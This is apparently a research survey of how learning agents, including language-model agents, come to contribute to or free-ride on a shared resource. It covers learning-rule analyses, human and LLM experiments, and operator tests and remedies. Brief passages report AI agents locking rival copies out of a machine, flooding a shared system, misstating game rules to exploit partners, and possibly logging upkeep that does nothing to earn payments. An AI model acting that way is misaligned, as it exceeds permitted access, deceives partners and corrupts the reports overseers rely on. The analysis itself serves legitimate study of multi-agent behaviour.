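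A group that settles on the wrong arrangement is in a worse position. If ten agents all become content in the same round, all ten are contributing in 78% of cases at R = 0.9 and 39% at R = 0.3. In most of the other cases at R = 0.9, nine contribute and one free-rides. The theorem relies on the group eventually leaving such arrangements, but with c above 10, each agent experiments less than once in 10^20 rounds, so in any real deployment the group will stay in the first arrangement it settles on.

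Raising ε to 0.5 makes agents experiment often enough to matter, with each agent experimenting in just under one in 1,000 rounds. But the agents then become content with almost anything, and at R = 0.9 they all contribute fully in only about 1% of the arrangements they settle on together.

Menon and Baras (2013) note in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* that the original rule has no convergence guarantee, and give conditions under which a modified version has one. Other researchers let agents tell each other whether they are content. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), versions with such messages now have explicit finite-time guarantees. These versions also need only a weaker condition than interdependence, because a disturbance can spread by message even when it doesn't spread through payoffs.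 Agents that receive these messages are no longer completely uncoupled.

### Noise in the payoffs

Small mistakes help aspiration learners leave joint free-riding, but random variation in payoffs is a problem for the content and discontent rule. Under this rule, an agent is certain to stay content only if its payoff exactly matches its benchmark. If server load changes every payoff slightly in each round, agents will keep becoming discontent even when they are all contributing.

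This can be repaired in theory. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a rule of this type still selects the highest total payoff when random disturbances affect payoffs. The proof requires the disturbances to be independent from round to round and to come from a finite set. A nightly spike in load that lasts for hours would violate the independence condition.

Win-continue, lose-reverse agents are also vulnerable, because each step changes their payoffs only slightly. When all ten raise their contributions by 0.01, each agent's payoff rises by 0.08 in the high-return store and 0.02 in the low-return one. Noise larger than these gains will often make agents reverse at different times. Larger steps would be easier to distinguish from noise, but each wrong move would reduce payoffs more.

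### One agent that always free-rides

Suppose one of the ten agents never contributes and the other nine follow Marden and colleagues' rule. The nine then play a smaller game among themselves, in which each contribution still returns more to the nine in total than the contributor gives up. The theorem therefore implies that the rule selects contribution by all nine. They earn 8.1 each in the high-return store, and the free-rider earns 9.1, slightly more than the 9.0 it would get by joining them.

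If there are more free-riders, the remaining k agents still end up contributing as long as kR is above 1, which allows up to six free-riders in the low-return store and eight in the high-return one. Cooperation holds up well against free-riders under this rule, but the rule gives their owners no reason to change them.

In a pair, however, if one agent never contributes, k is 1 and the rule leads the other to free-ride as well. An aspiration learner also ends up free-riding. At R = 0.9 and h = 0.1, one that is used to earning 1.8 alternates between its actions for about 30 rounds while its aspiration falls, and then settles on free-riding. Its partner then earns 1.0 per round, so the partner benefits only briefly from refusing to contribute.

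An agent that keeps exploring does more damage than one that always free-rides. A Q-learner with an exploration rate of 0.1 goes against its own estimates about once every 20 rounds. Each such move changes everyone's payoff and makes some of the other nine agents discontent. The new search that follows might take tens of thousands of rounds, so the group could hardly stay settled.

### People who cooperate without knowing it

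Psychologists have studied whether people can learn to cooperate when they don't know that anyone else is involved. In the "minimal social situation", which Joseph Sidowski introduced in the 1950s, each player chooses between two buttons, only one of which rewards another player. Neither button affects the payoff of the player who presses it.

Players who repeat rewarded choices and change unrewarded ones follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. If both players in a pair follow it strictly, they will cooperate from the third round at the latest, through the same steps that return two Q-learners with memory to joint contribution.

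In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues tested this with 85 people over 200 rounds, paying them 5 pence for each reward. In groups larger than two, each player's choice determined the payoff of the next player in a circle. Afterwards, no participant gave any sign of having guessed that other people were involved.

| Group size | Cooperative choices, rounds 1–50 | Cooperative choices, rounds 151–200 |
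|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 55% | 56% |

Only the pairs learned to cooperate more. Their increase in cooperation was significant in a time-series analysis but not in a simpler comparison of the four blocks of rounds (p = 0.09), and there were only ten pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Earlier experiments had typically reached about 75% cooperation.

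Groups of four failed even though strict switching would bring them to full cooperation too. The rule works from any start only when the group size is a power of two. People follow it much less consistently. Colman and colleagues could reproduce most of the results by simulating players who initially broke the rule 20% of the time after a reward and 50% of the time after no reward, with fewer errors later. An error takes two further rounds to correct in a pair but up to four in a group of four, where another error is likely before then.

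In further experiments, telling people that others could affect their payoffs didn't help, and neither did raising the stakes to a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence per round. Discussion helped more. Pairs that could talk every ten rounds reached 80% after 50 rounds, and two of five groups of three cooperated perfectly at the end, after the experimenter told them their payoffs were linked. Groups of four still showed almost no learning.

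The game differs from a public goods game in two ways. First, cooperating doesn't lower a player's own payoff, so there is no gain from free-riding to discover. The pairs' success therefore doesn't show that people would learn to contribute when contributing lowers their payoff, and contributions fell in the black-box public goods games described earlier. Second, a reward goes to only one other player and must pass around the circle before it can affect the player who started it, which makes cooperation harder in larger groups. A contribution to a data store, by contrast, reaches everyone at once.

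Group size can also matter when people know the game. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of different sizes. Cooperation fell as groups grew, even though the payoffs stayed the same for full cooperation, full defection and a single player acting differently from the rest.

### Whether such an agent is self-interested

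So and Ma suggest that uncoupled learning in a sense enforces selfish behaviour, since players who don't know what others want cannot deliberately help them. Marden and colleagues' rule shows that this lack of information is not enough to enforce selfishness. The rule favours the highest total payoff, although its agents know nothing about each other's payoffs and have no social preferences. The concern for the total comes from the designer, who chose a rule under which an agent that has just gained from free-riding may give up that gain.

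Ten owners have a good reason to agree on the rule, because it earns each agent 9.0 per round, far more than the 1.0 each would get if all ten were free-riders. But this doesn't give a single owner a reason to keep the rule once the others have adopted it, since switching to constant free-riding would raise that agent's payoff to 9.1. The owners then face the same dilemma in choosing rules that their agents faced in choosing actions.

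In a pair, a selfish owner has a stronger reason to keep an aspiration learner, at least when the alternative is a constant free-rider. An owner who makes that switch soon earns 1.0 instead of 1.8.

The conflict disappears when one owner controls the whole group. Marden and colleagues' main application is a wind farm, where a turbine that takes less energy from the wind can leave more for those behind it. The operator cares only about total power, not which turbine produces it. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would need some further reason to keep using the rule.

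## Testing whether language-model agents learn from payoffs or act on habits from training

The learning rules described so far are short enough to write down, and a developer knows which one an agent follows. An agent built on a large language model also has tendencies from its training, and it usually reads a description of the task before it acts. If ten such agents look after the data store and keep contributing, they might be responding to past payoffs, acting on something they worked out from the description, or following a general tendency to contribute a fair share whenever a prompt mentions a common pool.

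### Four ways a language-model agent can adapt

| Route | What changes | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the history | The text in the agent's prompt | Whatever the prompt shows, usually the rules and everyone's past contributions |
| Keeping notes | A summary the agent writes and reads again in later tasks | The agent's own account of what happened |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | The agent's own actions and the rewards that followed |
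| Selection by operators | Which model or prompt is in use | The operator's view of the results, sometimes including other agents' results |

Reinforcement learning comes closest to completely uncoupled learning. The model plays many games, and the training algorithm makes its choices more likely if they earned more than average and less likely if they earned less. This update needs only the agent's own actions and rewards, so the whole process is completely uncoupled as long as the prompt also hides the other players. An agent whose prompt lists the other players' moves can learn to respond to them, which makes the process uncoupled but not completely uncoupled.

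An agent that reads its history or notes is completely uncoupled only if they contain nothing but its own choices and payoffs, and the experiments below all show agents more than that. An operator who replaces an agent when its earnings drop below their usual level is using something like an aspiration rule. An operator who copies a better-earning competitor is using other players' payoffs, so that process isn't even uncoupled.

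### Contributions over repeated rounds

Four experiments had language models repeatedly play a linear public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let each agent choose every round between two pools, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) copied the set-up of a well-known experiment on people. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same group size and return as the low-return data store.

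| Experiment | Models | n | R | Rounds | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 0.23 | 15 | 69–94% on average |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o1-mini, o1-preview, o3-mini | 7 | 0.23 | 15 | 27–63% on average |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | Flat or slowly rising |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven open models | 3 | 0.5 | Up to 500 | 4–100%, with 80 past rounds visible |
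| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | Falling from about 55% |

The first experiment's R of 0.23 applies when all seven agents join the same pool. R is 0.8 with two members and 1.6 with one, so a lone member gains by contributing. For the third experiment, R follows from the payoffs, which were 1.5 per agent when everyone contributed and 1.0 when nobody did.

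Contributions fell in only one of the two ten-round experiments. In the baseline condition of Hu and colleagues, they fell by about 3 percentage points per round, close to the average of 2.4 points in experiments on people. The decline disappeared when agents saw each member's contribution instead of the group average, and also when one of the ten group members was a program that always contributed everything. Neither change affects the 0.7 units that an agent loses within a round for each unit it contributes, so payoffs can't be the whole cause of the decline.

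The game also differs from the data store in that wealth carries over from round to round, and agents contribute a share of what they have. Suppose two rounds remain and the other nine agents will contribute everything in the last one. If the tenth agent keeps a token now, it ends with 1 token. If it contributes the token, each of the ten gets 0.3. The other nine put their 2.7 tokens back into the pool, which returns 0.81 to the tenth agent, so it ends with 1.11. Contributing before the last round can therefore be in a selfish agent's interest, so these contribution rates are a poor guide to the data store.

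Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, randomness of output and other settings. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of a possible 20. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used one small model and a competitive description of the game. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of play for a type of game and do not revise it as the game goes on.

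Flat contributions alone don't justify that conclusion. When Teo asked the models how much they would give at various average contributions by the others, the largest model raised its answer by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave on average, about as much as human conditional cooperators do. A group of such agents, all copies of one model, may quickly reach a level where each matches the rest, and then stay there. Human groups contain free-riders and people who match imperfectly, so their average contributions drift down. A tester has to pair a model with partners that behave differently from it to find out whether it responds to others.

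Teo's models are also fairly small and date from 2024. Their cooperation showed almost no drop in the last round, even when the prompt said which round was last. Teo contrasts this with a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, in which 25 models from several companies stopped cooperating at the end of games of known length.

### Longer histories

An agent that learns from payoffs should learn more reliably that contributing lowers its payoff when it can see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues varied the number of visible rounds from 0 to 80, told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked them to aim for long-term reward. The table shows how often each model contributed.

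| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

Five of the seven models contributed less with a long history than with a short one. The timing would fit learning from payoffs. An agent in a group of three at R = 0.5 needs about 8 rounds to detect that contributing lowers its payoff, according to the averaging estimate used for the data store. GPT-OSS-120B's contributions fell from 50% with 5 visible rounds to 13% with 20.

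The first column is evidence against that explanation. Six of the models hardly contributed when they had no history, so they evidently understood the cost from the rules. A short history seems to have given them a reason to contribute anyway, since their partners might reciprocate. With a long history, they could still see old instances of free-riding.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history mattered or only its length by replacing 78 of 80 past rounds with invented records of cooperation in another game, the Trust Game. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone did not cause the earlier drop. The result doesn't show whether the models responded to payoffs or to other players' behaviour, because a history of unbroken cooperation also contains no round in which a player gained by holding back.

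In another test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B without any payoffs, using written reasoning from the public goods game that was selected for its attention to the long term. The model's contribution rate with 80 visible rounds rose from 50% to 99.9%, and it also cooperated more in three games that the training did not cover. About 98% of the selected examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned that decision along with the style of reasoning.

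*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents use a history. Fifty agents decided in each of six rounds whether to join a project at an announced price. Joining was worth more when more agents joined, and agents that stayed out earned nothing, so this was not a free-rider problem. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current price. An agent that reasons about the others should therefore do equally well whatever order the prices come in.

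For GPT-5, the order of prices mattered. With weak links between the agents' payoffs and steadily rising prices, seeing three past rounds cut the typical gap between actual and equilibrium participation from 6.2 agents to 0.8. In one sequence where prices jumped up and down, it cut the gap only from 15.9 to 7.3. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly extended trends, and that the benefit of history largely disappeared when prices had no trend. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong. In the other jumping sequence, the gap fell from 17.2 to 3.3, so the agents learned something useful from irregular prices too.

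### Reasoning models and free-riding

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. The four ordinary models never contributed that little.

o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 46% of its tokens at the low reasoning setting, 55% at the medium one and 63% at the high one, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. At the high setting it still earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that each agent would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, because its agents spent heavily on punishing each other. The agents could see everyone's payoffs, so we can't tell whether the free-riders worked out from the rules that contributing would lower their own payoffs or noticed that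 low contributors earned more.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. With 80 visible rounds, Mistral-7B always contributed when it answered immediately and contributed half the time when it reasoned first. Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it answered immediately but did so about half the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to move a model away from its habit, whether that habit is to contribute or not.

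One-shot games give a baseline for how models behave when they know the payoffs and have no future rounds to consider. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the exception. When the prompt added a score for how similarly the two players make decisions, six of the models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. In their written reasoning, they often treated the other player's choice as likely to match their own. The similarity score had a much weaker effect with more than two players.

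A learner that sees only its own payoffs could not respond to such a score. Ten agents running the same model might therefore contribute in response to information that they are alike, even if free-riding earned higher payoffs in every log they were given.

### Contributions that cannot pay

The clearest evidence of habit comes from a game in which contributing sometimes benefits no one. In the version used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per player, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a stated probability.

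At a risk of 10%, players keep an average of 36 units if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share of the target. Reaching the target leaves the group better off only when the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, contributing only lowers players' payoffs. The table shows average contributions out of 40, first for three prompts at zero risk and then for the third prompt at two other risks. The third prompt told the agent that only its own payoff mattered.

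| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

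Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level. Concern for the group can't explain this, since the group gained nothing from these contributions. A strongly risk-averse player might reasonably contribute an equal share at a 10% risk, but not at zero.

When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two strategies paid more at a given risk, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. Their contributions stayed almost the same, so a failure to understand the payoffs does not fully explain their behavior. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk, and only after the prompt stated a selfish goal.

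The models did respond to what their partners contributed. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that always contributed 0, always 2 or always 4. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Some models also kept contributing after the outcome was settled, when their contributions could no longer affect it. With partners that always gave 4, Grok 4.20 wasted 16.2 units per game this way, and Qwen3-235B wasted 8.1. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may be due to arithmetic errors.

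Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 are also among the models that always defected in the single Prisoner's Dilemma (Huynh and colleagues used Grok's non-reasoning variant). The two results can both be right. Defection is the well-known answer to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a group target and a fixed number of rounds suggest dividing the target by the number of rounds. The habit depends on what kind of problem the model thinks it is facing, so testing it in a single game will miss its other habits.

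### What notes carry over

The experiment by Hu and colleagues included a small test of note-keeping. Every three rounds, each agent summarised its recent reasoning. After round ten, it played a single round with nine strangers, with only its last summary to draw on. Agents from groups with one or two unconditional contributors gave no more than agents from groups without any. Contributions differed far more between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens out of 10, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. However, GPT-4.1 gave more if it had previously played with two unconditional contributors in a group where all contributions were public.

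So the notes mostly failed to carry cooperation into a new setting. This doesn't show whether notes can carry a lesson about payoffs between runs of the same task, which matters more for the data store. An agent that writes "upkeep takes more than it returns" after each session could combine evidence from many sessions, even if each is too short to show this on its own.

### Training on the agent's own reward

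Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player dilemmas. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, presented without its name and with the actions labelled A and B. In the other two, players divided items they valued differently, and they exchanged messages first in only one of these.

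Models from every family learned to play greedily in every game when trained only on their own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models at first earned more than the payoff for joint defection, but their earnings gradually fell to that level. In the game with messages, they learned to tell the truth about how much they valued the coins and then claim all of them. Each agent in pairs trained this way earned 27.5 per round, compared with 49.9 in pairs trained on the sum of both rewards.

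Both players used the same weights, and Q-learners that share their estimates can learn to cooperate. But those Q-learners switch actions abruptly and together, while the language models' training gradually raised the probability of whatever earned more against the current partner. Under the Roth-Erev rule, a large payoff that the agent receives whatever it does slows learning. It would not do so in the language models' training, which subtracted the average result of comparable games from each result.

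A high return may therefore protect cooperation much less during training than in a live group. An agent in the high-return data store needs about 2,900 rounds to detect the cost of contributing, and 150 training games of 20 rounds provide 3,000. The weights don't change while the algorithm collects a batch of games, so the other agents' habits stay fixed, as that estimate assumes. A strong habit of contributing would delay detection, because an agent that almost never free-rides produces few examples of the payoff from free-riding. This is a prediction because it concerns groups of ten agents, and Piche and colleagues trained only pairs.

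An agent trained only on its own reward can learn either greed or cooperation, because the best reply depends on its partner. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, it learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating the rules. The agent learned to cooperate when its fixed partner cooperated with cooperators and punished greed. They had trained that partner with Advantage Alignment, a method that uses both players' rewards during training, so it is not uncoupled. Two of eight runs with this method still ended in greedy play.

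### Selection by operators

An operator who compares agents within one group sees a much larger advantage to free-riding than the agents gain from it. In the high-return data store, a free-rider among nine contributors earns 1.0 more than each of them (9.1 versus 8.1), but only 0.1 more than if it had contributed. At every R, the difference between two agents' payoffs equals the difference between their contributions, because both receive the same amount from the pool. An operator who keeps the top earner will therefore select free-riders quickly, even where the agents would need thousands of rounds to learn to free-ride.

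Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection among their five models. In a population of one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its groupmates. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly an equal share.

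Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, seem to have found the opposite effect of group size. They asked three models to write strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction and then turn those strategies into code, so that they could simulate groups of up to 256 agents over 20 rounds. In a further simulation, 512 users copied the model and instruction of users who earned more.

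| Public goods game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Users with the Collective instruction at the end | 40% | 11% |
| Share of the possible gain from cooperation achieved | 65% | 4% |

Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept groups at six, so agents in successful groups could outdo agents in failing ones. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population the same. If half the users choose the Collective instruction, on average one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users and does very well. This almost never happens with groups of 64, so the large groups are all similar and only the advantage of free-riding within each group remains.

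The return also fell as the groups grew, because the growth factor stayed at 2, so the table can't be used to predict what happens when more agents join a data store with a fixed R.

The instruction mattered even before any selection. When every strategy came from the Selfish instruction, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies earned close to the lowest possible total, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's still cooperated well.

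### A black-box test for language models

None of these experiments can show that an agent learns from its payoffs, because every agent could base its choices on something besides its payoffs. Some prompts even include a reason to contribute. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a prompt for ten agents at R = 0.5 gives the payoff formula and adds that "the group earns more when contributions are high".

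The black-box test outlined earlier removes this information. In detail, a version for language models could work as follows:

1. Ask the agent to put between 0 and 20 units into an unexplained process each round, and show it only its own inputs and payoffs. Mention no pool, group or other player.
2. Multiply the payoffs by an odd number and add a constant, so that the agent is less likely to recognise a textbook game.
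3. State the same goal in every version, namely to earn as much as possible. Without it, flat contributions might only mean that the agent was not trying to earn.
4. Use scripted partners that contribute everything or nothing at random, and vary R and n.
5. Repeat each combination with the full rules and the partners' contributions on display, and compare how fast contributions change per round.
6. Ask afterwards what the agent thought the task was, and set aside runs in which it guessed.

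The choice of R and n determines what a 40-round test can detect. The table applies the earlier averaging estimate to five games.

| n | R | Rounds needed to detect the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 130 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2,900 |

In the black box, a payoff learner's contributions should fall within 40 rounds in the first three games and hardly change in the last two. An additional game with R above 1 would test whether contributions rise when contributing increases the learner's own payoff.

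| Black box | Full description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions fall, faster where the cost is easier to detect | They fall at a similar rate | Learning from payoffs is enough to explain the behaviour |
| They fall | They stay high | The description sustains contributions, through habit, concern for the group or hope of reciprocity |
| They stay level in every game | They start near zero | The agent calculates the cost from the rules but doesn't learn it from results |
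| They stay level in every game | They stay level at every R | The agent follows a fixed habit |

The third pattern is a reason to compare starting levels as well as slopes, since contributions that start at zero cannot fall. The second pattern needs a follow-up test with R = 0, where contributing helps nobody. An agent that still contributes in that test is acting on habit, as most models did in the collective-risk game.

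The same design can test separately the different ways an agent adapts. Leaving all 40 rounds in the prompt tests how well the agent learns from its history. Clearing the prompt between sessions and keeping only the agent's summary tests how useful its notes are. Training the weights on black-box games tests reinforcement learning. Running the trained agent on the full description afterwards would show whether what it learned carries over to a task it recognises as shared.

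No published experiment appears to have combined these steps, but two have used some of them. Piche and colleagues hid the game's name and action labels from the models, but not the partner. Huynh and colleagues didn't tell the models that their partners were scripted, but did explain the rules.

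## Judging a deployment of independent agents and changing its outcome

A black-box test requires control over what the agents see, but an operator judging a group that is already running may have only logs and configuration files. The operator can still make a useful forecast by answering six questions. They are best answered in the order below, because an early answer can make later questions unimportant.

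### Six questions about a running group

1. Who adapts, and by what route? Agents may change by several routes at once, including replacement by their owners, and the fastest usually decides the outcome. If an owner copies the top earner over the lowest earner once a week, one free-rider among nine contributors becomes ten free-riders in nine weeks, however slowly the agents themselves learn. Copies of one model also tend to change together. In an experiment that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave a new code branch exactly the same name.
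2. What does each agent observe? The operator should check shared files, dashboards and tool outputs as well as the intended interface, since any of them can reveal other agents' actions or payoffs.
3. What are n and R? The operator can calculate R from the combined logs even if no agent can, by checking how one agent's payoff changes when another contributes more. It is worth measuring at several contribution levels, because the first agent to do upkeep may gain from it even if the tenth does not.
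4. How does an agent value actions it did not take? If it updates its estimates of all actions equally fast, it will learn to free-ride, and the remaining questions matter little.
5. How much do the agents explore, and does exploration fade? Randomness keeps directional learners contributing but helps Q-learners discover that free-riding pays.
6. Who can join? A newcomer may free-ride, explore constantly or learn faster than the rest.

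### Forecasts for the two data stores

If each of the ten agents sees only its own log, no new agents can join, and the owners don't replace any, the learning rule determines most of the outcome.

| Learning rule | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth-Erev | 24% contribute after 100 rounds, 3% after 10,000 | 46% after 10,000 rounds | Forgetting old payoffs, which speeds the decline |
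| Directional, probabilities kept between 0.1 and 0.9 | Levels off near 17% | Levels off near 35% | Letting probabilities reach zero |
| Q-learning, only the chosen action updated | No reliable forecast for ten agents | No reliable forecast for ten agents | More exploration, or information about the other action |
| Q-learning, both actions updated | Free-riding preferred after 18 rounds | Free-riding preferred after 47 rounds | A change in the payoffs |
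| Content and discontent agents | Full or nearly full contribution, after a very long search | The same, after a shorter search | Noisy payoffs, or a newcomer that keeps exploring |

In the low-return store, the operator should expect ordinary payoff learners to soon do little upkeep. The high-return store will probably look stable. At one round per minute, an agent that averages its payoffs needs about two days to detect the cost of contributing, and at one round per hour it needs four months. Roth-Erev agents playing once a minute would take about 570 years to fall to 40%.

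That apparent stability depends on what the agents don't know. It could end if they were given a shared scoreboard, if an update gave them the value of R, or if an owner started replacing low earners. For Q-learners that update only the chosen action, the operator has to run a trial, and a trial of fewer than about 3,000 rounds would reveal little at R = 0.9.

### Why behaviour reveals little about values

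Even an agent that understands the game perfectly reveals little by contributing. Suppose it counts each other agent's payoff at a fraction w of its own. A unit of upkeep costs it 1 − R and gives R to each of the n − 1 others, so it contributes if

w > (1 − R) / (R(n − 1))

The threshold is 26% in the low-return store (R = 0.3) and 1.2% in the high-return one (R = 0.9). An agent with w = 2% would therefore contribute nothing in the first and everything in the second, although its values are the same in both. Even an agent with w = 20%, which cares much more about the others, would free-ride in the low-return store.

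Free-riding can also come from missing information. An agent that would help others can't if nothing in its log shows that they exist. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and when the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, which is enough to explain the result without assuming that the agents were indifferent to each other.

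In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, and some locked the others out of the machine. Many groups made peace once they recognised that their instructions conflicted. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Someone who observed only the first hour would have misjudged what these agents valued.

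### Changes that tell the cases apart

An operator can learn more by changing one condition and watching how the group responds. The table assumes that agents with social preferences know the rules and that payoff learners can use any new feedback they get.

| Change | Payoff learner | Agent with social preferences | Conditional cooperator | Agent with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | Declines gradually | Stops at once if w is between 1.2% and 26% | Follows the others | No change |
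| R falls below 0.1 | Declines gradually | Stops at once | Follows the others | No change |
| Feedback adds what the other action would have paid | Declines, within about 50 rounds at R = 0.9 | No change | No change | No change |
| A hidden free-rider replaces a contributor | Little change, unless it has memory or an aspiration level | No change | No change | No change |
| A visible free-rider replaces a contributor | Little change, with the same exceptions | Contributes less if it dislikes unequal outcomes | Contributes less | No change |

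How quickly agents respond to a fall in R matters as much as the direction of their response. Payoff learners and agents with weak social preferences both contribute less, but an agent that knows the rules can change in the next round, while a payoff learner needs new experience first. Below R = 0.1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff, so concern for the group no longer explains why an agent contributes.

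One group is rarely enough for these tests, because luck has a large effect on a group's average at R = 0.9. The operator needs about seven groups per condition to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two conditions among Roth-Erev learners.

### Changing what contributing pays

The most direct remedy is to pay contributors. A payment of s per unit changes the gain from contributing to R + s − 1, which is positive if s is above 0.7 in the low-return store or 0.1 in the high-return one. But if the payment is just above the threshold, the gain is as hard to detect as the original cost was. By the averaging estimate used earlier, an agent needs about (6R / (R + s − 1))² rounds to notice that contributing now increases its payoff.

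| Change | Gain from contributing, R = 0.3 | Rounds to detect | Gain from contributing, R = 0.9 | Rounds to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | 7 | −0.1 | 2,900 |
| Small payment (0.8 at R = 0.3, 0.2 at R = 0.9) | +0.1 | 320 | +0.1 | 2,900 |
| Payment of 1.1 | +0.4 | 20 | +1.0 | 29 |
| R raised to 1.1 for everyone | +0.1 | 4,400 | +0.1 | 4,400 |
| Reward equal to the group's total payoff | +2.0 | 36 | +8.0 | 36 |
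| Reward equal to the agent's own effect on that total | +2.0 | 2 | +8.0 | 2 |

Paying contributors works better than making the store more valuable to everyone, because a higher R also increases the variation that the other agents cause. The agents can fund the payment through an equal levy. Each contributor then pays a tenth of its own subsidy, so the payment must exceed 0.78 or 0.11. When all ten contribute, each gets back what it pays in.

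If the payment later stops, agents at R = 0.9 again need about 2,900 rounds to detect that contributing lowers their own payoffs. This number doesn't depend on how often the agents contribute, as long as they all contribute equally often, because when everyone mostly contributes, payoffs vary less but each agent also tries free-riding less. A temporary payment can therefore have a lasting effect in the high-return store, while contributions in the low-return store would soon fall again. The main side effect of the payment is that agents learn to produce whatever the operator measures. If it depends on logged upkeep, an agent may learn to log upkeep that does nothing.

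Smaller groups help only in some cases. If the ten agents split into two groups of five, each with its own store and R still at 0.9, the best possible payoff falls from 9.0 to 4.5, and an agent can detect that contributing lowers its own payoff in 1,300 rounds instead of 2,900. If the agents instead divide a fixed saving with a growth factor of 9, the split raises R from 0.9 to 1.8, so each agent gains from its own contribution.

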